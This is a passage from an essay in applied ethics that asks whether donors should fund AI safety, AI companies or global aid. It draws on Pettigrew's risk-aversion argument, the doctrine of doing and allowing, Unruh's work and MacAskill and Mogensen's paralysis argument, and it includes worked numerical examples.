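Some futures might be worse than a catastrophe worth zero, the worst outcome for the world considered so far. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that when such futures are included, risk aversion about the world can be a reason against preventing extinction. His model has four possible futures, whose value he measures in years of extremely happy human life.

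| Future | Value | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donation to prevent extinction lowers its probability by 1 in 100,000 and makes the other three futures proportionally more likely. The donation's expected value is excellent, about a billion happy years, because the long happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one.

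If r(p) = p^1.5, a coin flip for 100 units is worth about 35. The chance of the happy future then counts as about 1 in 32 million, and that of the miserable one as about 1 in 7 million. The miserable future gets almost five times the weight of the happy one, so making both more likely does harm. Pettigrew finds that a donor at least slightly more cautious than this should prefer a charity that brings about a peaceful end to humanity.

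Pettigrew also argues that donors who aren't risk-averse might have to act as if they were. Suppose eight climbers are roped together, and their leader must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because someone who might seriously harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are risk-averse, so a donor whose choice affects everyone may have to be risk-averse too.

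In his model, the conclusion holds for any probability of extinction, but it depends on other inputs. At an exponent of 1.5, it fails if the happy future is more than about 2.5 times as good as he assumed, perhaps because art and science have value beyond the pleasure they give. It also fails if enough of the donation goes towards making the future better as well as longer, though that share must be larger for more cautious donors.

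Much of the effect comes from assuming that the happy future is so unlikely. Preventing extinction then resembles one of Buchak's lottery tickets, which cautious people don't value. In the running example, though, survival is likely. Suppose some surviving worlds are as bad as the good ones are good, at −100 units, and the programme raises the chances of both in proportion. With r(p) = p², preventing catastrophe is still worthwhile unless the chance of a bad surviving world is about 41% or more. The threshold under expected value is 45%, so risk aversion makes little difference in this example.

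Pettigrew is unsure what to conclude from his argument. He hopes it will make people think harder about risk without changing where they give or leading them to reject effective altruism. The argument doesn't especially support bednets, since a donor who followed it fully would fund efforts to cause human extinction. It does give donors choosing among AI safety grants a reason to ask which disasters each grant makes less likely. The miserable future he describes is one in which a small group enslaves nearly everyone else. A donor who is risk-averse about the world should be keen to prevent that, and wary of any method for controlling AI that might help such a group take power.

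## Causing harm versus failing to help

Many people who aren't especially cautious think it is worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it. On this view, a donor whose grant makes an AI catastrophe more likely has done something worse than a donor who buys bednets and leaves the risk as it was. This view could support the fourth premise. It rules out fewer grants than risk aversion about one's own impact does, because a donor who only wants to avoid causing harm has no objection to a grant that will probably achieve nothing.

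### The doctrine of doing and allowing

According to the *doctrine of doing and allowing*, the reasons against doing harm are stronger than those against allowing an equal harm. Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their outcomes, reject this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* notes that almost everyone else accepts it.

In an example from the philosopher Philippa Foot, you are driving to save five people from a rising tide, but you can only reach them in time by running over someone on the road. Most people think you must let the five drown. In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) point out that the doctrine alone can't explain this, because driving on also actively saves five people. We must also believe that the reasons against harming people are stronger than the reasons for giving them equal benefits. The case for bednets also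 depends on this belief, since the AI grant might save people as well as harm them.

Warren Quinn defended the doctrine by arguing that if other people could injure you whenever they stood to gain more than you lost, your body would in effect belong to the community. James Rachels attacked it with a pair of cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath, while Jones plans to do the same but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Jones seems just as bad as Smith. Quinn answers that the doctrine is about how much justification an act needs, and that two acts with no justification can be equally bad. Donors do have a justification, the lives they expect to save, so they need to know whether it is good enough.

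### From certain harm to risk

Donors rarely know that a grant will do harm. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, extends the doctrine to risk by comparing two people. One pushes a boulder that might roll over somebody, and the other fails to stop a boulder that is just as likely to do so. She argues that the reason against pushing is stronger than the reason to stop the boulder, whatever the probability, but leaves open how much stronger.

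The simplest way to fill this gap is to multiply the expected harm by a fixed weight, k. In the first section's example, the safety programme's expected benefit is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 percentage points and its expected harm is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 points, so it is worth

1.2 − 0.4k

If causing harm counts 1.75 times as much as providing an equal benefit (k = 1.75), the programme is only as good as aid worth 0.5 points. At k = 3, it is no better than doing nothing. Someone who refuses to run over one person to save five seems to use a k of at least 5, which would imply rejecting the programme.

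But that weight would also rule out choices many people would accept. Suppose a disease kills 30 in every million children, and a vaccine prevents all of these deaths but kills 10 in every million. (Real vaccines are far safer.) The vaccine saves three children for each one it kills, the same ratio of benefit to harm as the safety programme. Many parents would still choose it because it cuts their own child's risk of death by two-thirds, whereas the person run over on the road to the beach gets nothing in return.

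A medicine trial is different because the people who take the risk may not benefit. Volunteers in the first trial of a drug are often healthy, and future patients get most of the benefit. The trial is acceptable largely because the volunteers agreed to it. Researchers must not secretly give the drug to strangers, however useful the results would be. They also start with small doses and stop if people fall ill.

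Like the vaccine, the safety programme endangers the same people it protects but makes them safer on average. Nobody asked for their consent, as with the drug in the coffee, but this seems less serious here because without the programme they would still face a 10% risk that they never agreed to. Compensation, sometimes proposed as a way to make imposed risks acceptable, would not help after an extinction.

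An investor in an AI company has a weaker defence, because shareholders receive the profits while everybody shares the danger. Unruh's discussion of offsetting also raises a problem for Jaan Tallinn's policy of spending his AI profits on safety. She describes Anna, who releases extra toxic waste into a river and filters out an equal amount at the same time. Unruh thinks Anna hasn't violated the constraint against doing harm, because nobody downstream is at greater risk. Anna would violate it if she cleaned the air instead, or protected people on only one bank. If Tallinn's investment in Anthropic increased the danger, people have already lived with the increase for years, and his stake has not yet paid for any safety work. He might still do more good than harm on average, but unlike Anna, he can't claim to have offset the danger as he created it.

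### What a funder is responsible for

A grant usually does harm only through what somebody else does with it. Quinn suggested that the doctrine might not cover harm that is remote from our own acts and caused more directly by other people's wrongdoing. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with the case of an arms trader. A dictator wants to buy weapons to murder civilians, and will buy them from a competitor if the trader refuses. Most people think the trader should refuse, even though the dictator chooses to commit the murders and refusing would save nobody.

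This weakens the excuse that venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic if Tallinn hadn't. If they would have, his investment didn't backfire, but it could still have been wrong, just as selling the weapons would be. The comparison is unfair to Tallinn in one respect, because the trader knows the buyer intends murder, whereas Anthropic's founders promised to be more careful than their competitors.

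What the funder could foresee therefore matters a great deal. If a neighbour delays a driver with a chat and the driver later hits a pedestrian, nobody blames the neighbour, although the accident wouldn't have happened without the chat. Unruh suggests that the doctrine covers only harm that follows directly from what we do or that we could reasonably have foreseen. Woollard, in *Doing/Allowing and the Deliberative Requirement*, argues that people can't keep track of every consequence of their behaviour, so they only have to respond to harms they can easily become aware of.

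Suppose a donor's grantee leaves to start a company like Mechanize, against the donor's wishes. If nothing suggested this would happen, the donor is more like the neighbour than the arms trader. The donor is more responsible if the application mentioned the plan or if several earlier grantees had done the same, and more responsible still if they renewed the grant after learning of the plan.

The funder's share of the money may also matter. Unruh measures Anna's contribution to the harm from the river by her share of the waste in it. By that standard, Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI contributed far more to any harm than a $1,000 gift would have, even if OpenAI could have replaced either. But the effects of a dollar vary more than those of a litre of waste. An early grant can attract other funders, and a grant for safety research may free the company's own money for building more powerful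 models.

A funder could also be partly responsible for harm, but less so than someone who does it directly. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland think there is a middle category, *enabling* harm, which is easier to justify than doing harm but harder to justify than allowing it. Their examples mostly involve removing a barrier, such as a safety net, so a grant doesn't fit perfectly. If a grant does count as enabling harm, the weight k should be lower than for running somebody over. But a weight of just 2 is enough to make aid better than the safety programme.

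Past harm can also be a reason to keep funding AI safety. In another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, somebody who poisoned a teapot that morning can either warn the person about to drink from it or save five strangers from drowning. Intuitively, she must warn her own victim. If so, a funder that helped start a dangerous race between AI companies can't make up for it by switching to bednets, and has a stronger reason to reduce the danger than a donor who had no part in it.

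### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that the doctrine, taken seriously, forbids nearly everything. Driving to the supermarket, like helping the old lady across the road in Greaves's example, affects which children are born, and those children grow up to drive cars. An average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in 1,000 are fatal, so roughly one motorist in a hundred is involved in a fatal accident. If a shopping trip changes the identities of several hundred future drivers, it almost certainly leads to somebody's death. It probably also prevents about as many deaths as it causes, but if harm counts for more than benefit, the deaths prevented don't fully offset the deaths caused.

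To support this last step, MacAskill and Mogensen imagine that you are offered $1 to roll a pair of enchanted dice. If you roll below the average, you save a life, and otherwise you kill someone. They think anyone who accepts the doctrine must refuse to roll, and that going shopping is much like rolling. Staying at home also leads to some deaths and prevents others, but you merely allow those deaths. The doctrine therefore seems to require doing as little as possible, which they consider absurd.

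The argument applies to bednets too, because saving a child's life changes the future more than a shopping trip does. Suppose a donation saves ten children and, over the following centuries, causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000 others. The donation is worth ten lives if all lives count equally, but 10 + 1,000 − 2,000 = −990 if each death it causes counts double.

One response is to ignore effects that nobody can foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen object that there is no sensible cutoff for which effects to ignore. Suppose you may ignore any harm whose probability is below some threshold, and pressing a button has a chance just below it of killing one person. If you then learn that the button has the same chance of killing a million people instead, you ought to reconsider pressing it. Unruh adds that harm can be foreseeable even when its details aren't. Somebody who tips an unknown chemical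 into a well, knowing only that it will eventually turn poisonous, can't say who will suffer or when, but still has a strong reason not to do it.

Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, argues that doing harm is no worse than allowing it if the act, judged beforehand, doesn't increase anyone's risk of suffering harm. A trip to the supermarket meets this condition because, as far as anybody can tell, it is as likely to save any particular future person as to kill them.

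MacAskill and Mogensen had already criticised a similar idea. They imagine a town that could buy a self-driving ambulance built to run over a pedestrian whenever this would save more patients on board. Each resident is as likely as any other to be a patient or a pedestrian, so the ambulance improves everyone's chance of survival, but they think it would be wrong to use it. If they are right, the vaccine and the safety programme might be wrong too. A defender could reply that the ambulance runs over a particular person it could have avoided, while the vaccine and the programme never single out a victim. It is debatable whether that difference is important enough.

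MacAskill and Mogensen suggest that the argument doesn't rule out acts that aim to improve the very long-term future, such as reducing the risk of extinction. Unlike the benefits of shopping, the intended benefits of these acts are not tiny compared with their unforeseen effects. But the argument would still rule out almost everything else, which they admit is extraordinarily demanding.

These ways out have different implications for the donor's choice.

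| Way out | May the donor buy bednets? | May the donor fund AI safety? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore effects nobody can foresee | Yes | Only if the foreseeable harm, such as faster AI progress, is small enough |
| Excuse harm that comes about through other people's choices | Yes | Usually |
| Excuse acts that increase nobody's risk | Yes, if side effects such as insecticide resistance are small enough to ignore | Yes, if the grant lowers everyone's risk on average |
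| Exempt acts that aim to improve the long-term future | No | Yes, if the grant does good on average |
| Give up the doctrine | Yes, if nets have the higher expected value | Yes, if the grant has the higher expected value |

Ignoring unforeseeable effects gives bednets the clearest advantage, but only over AI grants that could foreseeably do harm. Looking at each person's risk helps donors tell good AI grants from bad ones, but not choose between AI safety and aid. MacAskill and Mogensen's suggestion favours AI safety over bednets, so a donor who defends bednets on the grounds that causing harm is worse than failing to help needs a different reply to the paralysis argument.

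### Which grants the doctrine counts against

The doctrine counts most heavily against funding AI companies. A donor can easily foresee that a company that builds more powerful AI will use the money to do so, and many of the people the company endangers own no shares in it. The size of the possible benefit doesn't excuse the investment. Many defenders of the doctrine think it is permissible to kill one person to save a million, but with AI the possible harm may be as large as the possible benefit.

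Alignment research that could improve commercial products is harder to judge. Its harm comes through companies that choose to use the results, but funders should be able to foresee this because training with human feedback, which came partly from alignment research, was used to build ChatGPT. The doctrine provides a much weaker objection to research with no clear route to more powerful AI, such as some mathematical work on how agents make decisions. That research might lead to harm through an unexpected discovery, but saving a child's life with a bednet could also have harmful effects that nobody expects.

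Suppose an investment in an AI company has an expected benefit of 3 units and an expected harm of 2, a grant for mathematical theory has an expected benefit of 0.6 and an expected harm of 0.02, and aid is worth 0.5. If harm and benefit count equally, the investment is worth 1 and the theory grant 0.58, so the investment is the best option. If harm counts double, the investment is worth −1 and the theory grant 0.56. A donor who takes the doctrine seriously should therefore refuse to invest, but can still prefer the theory grant to aid.
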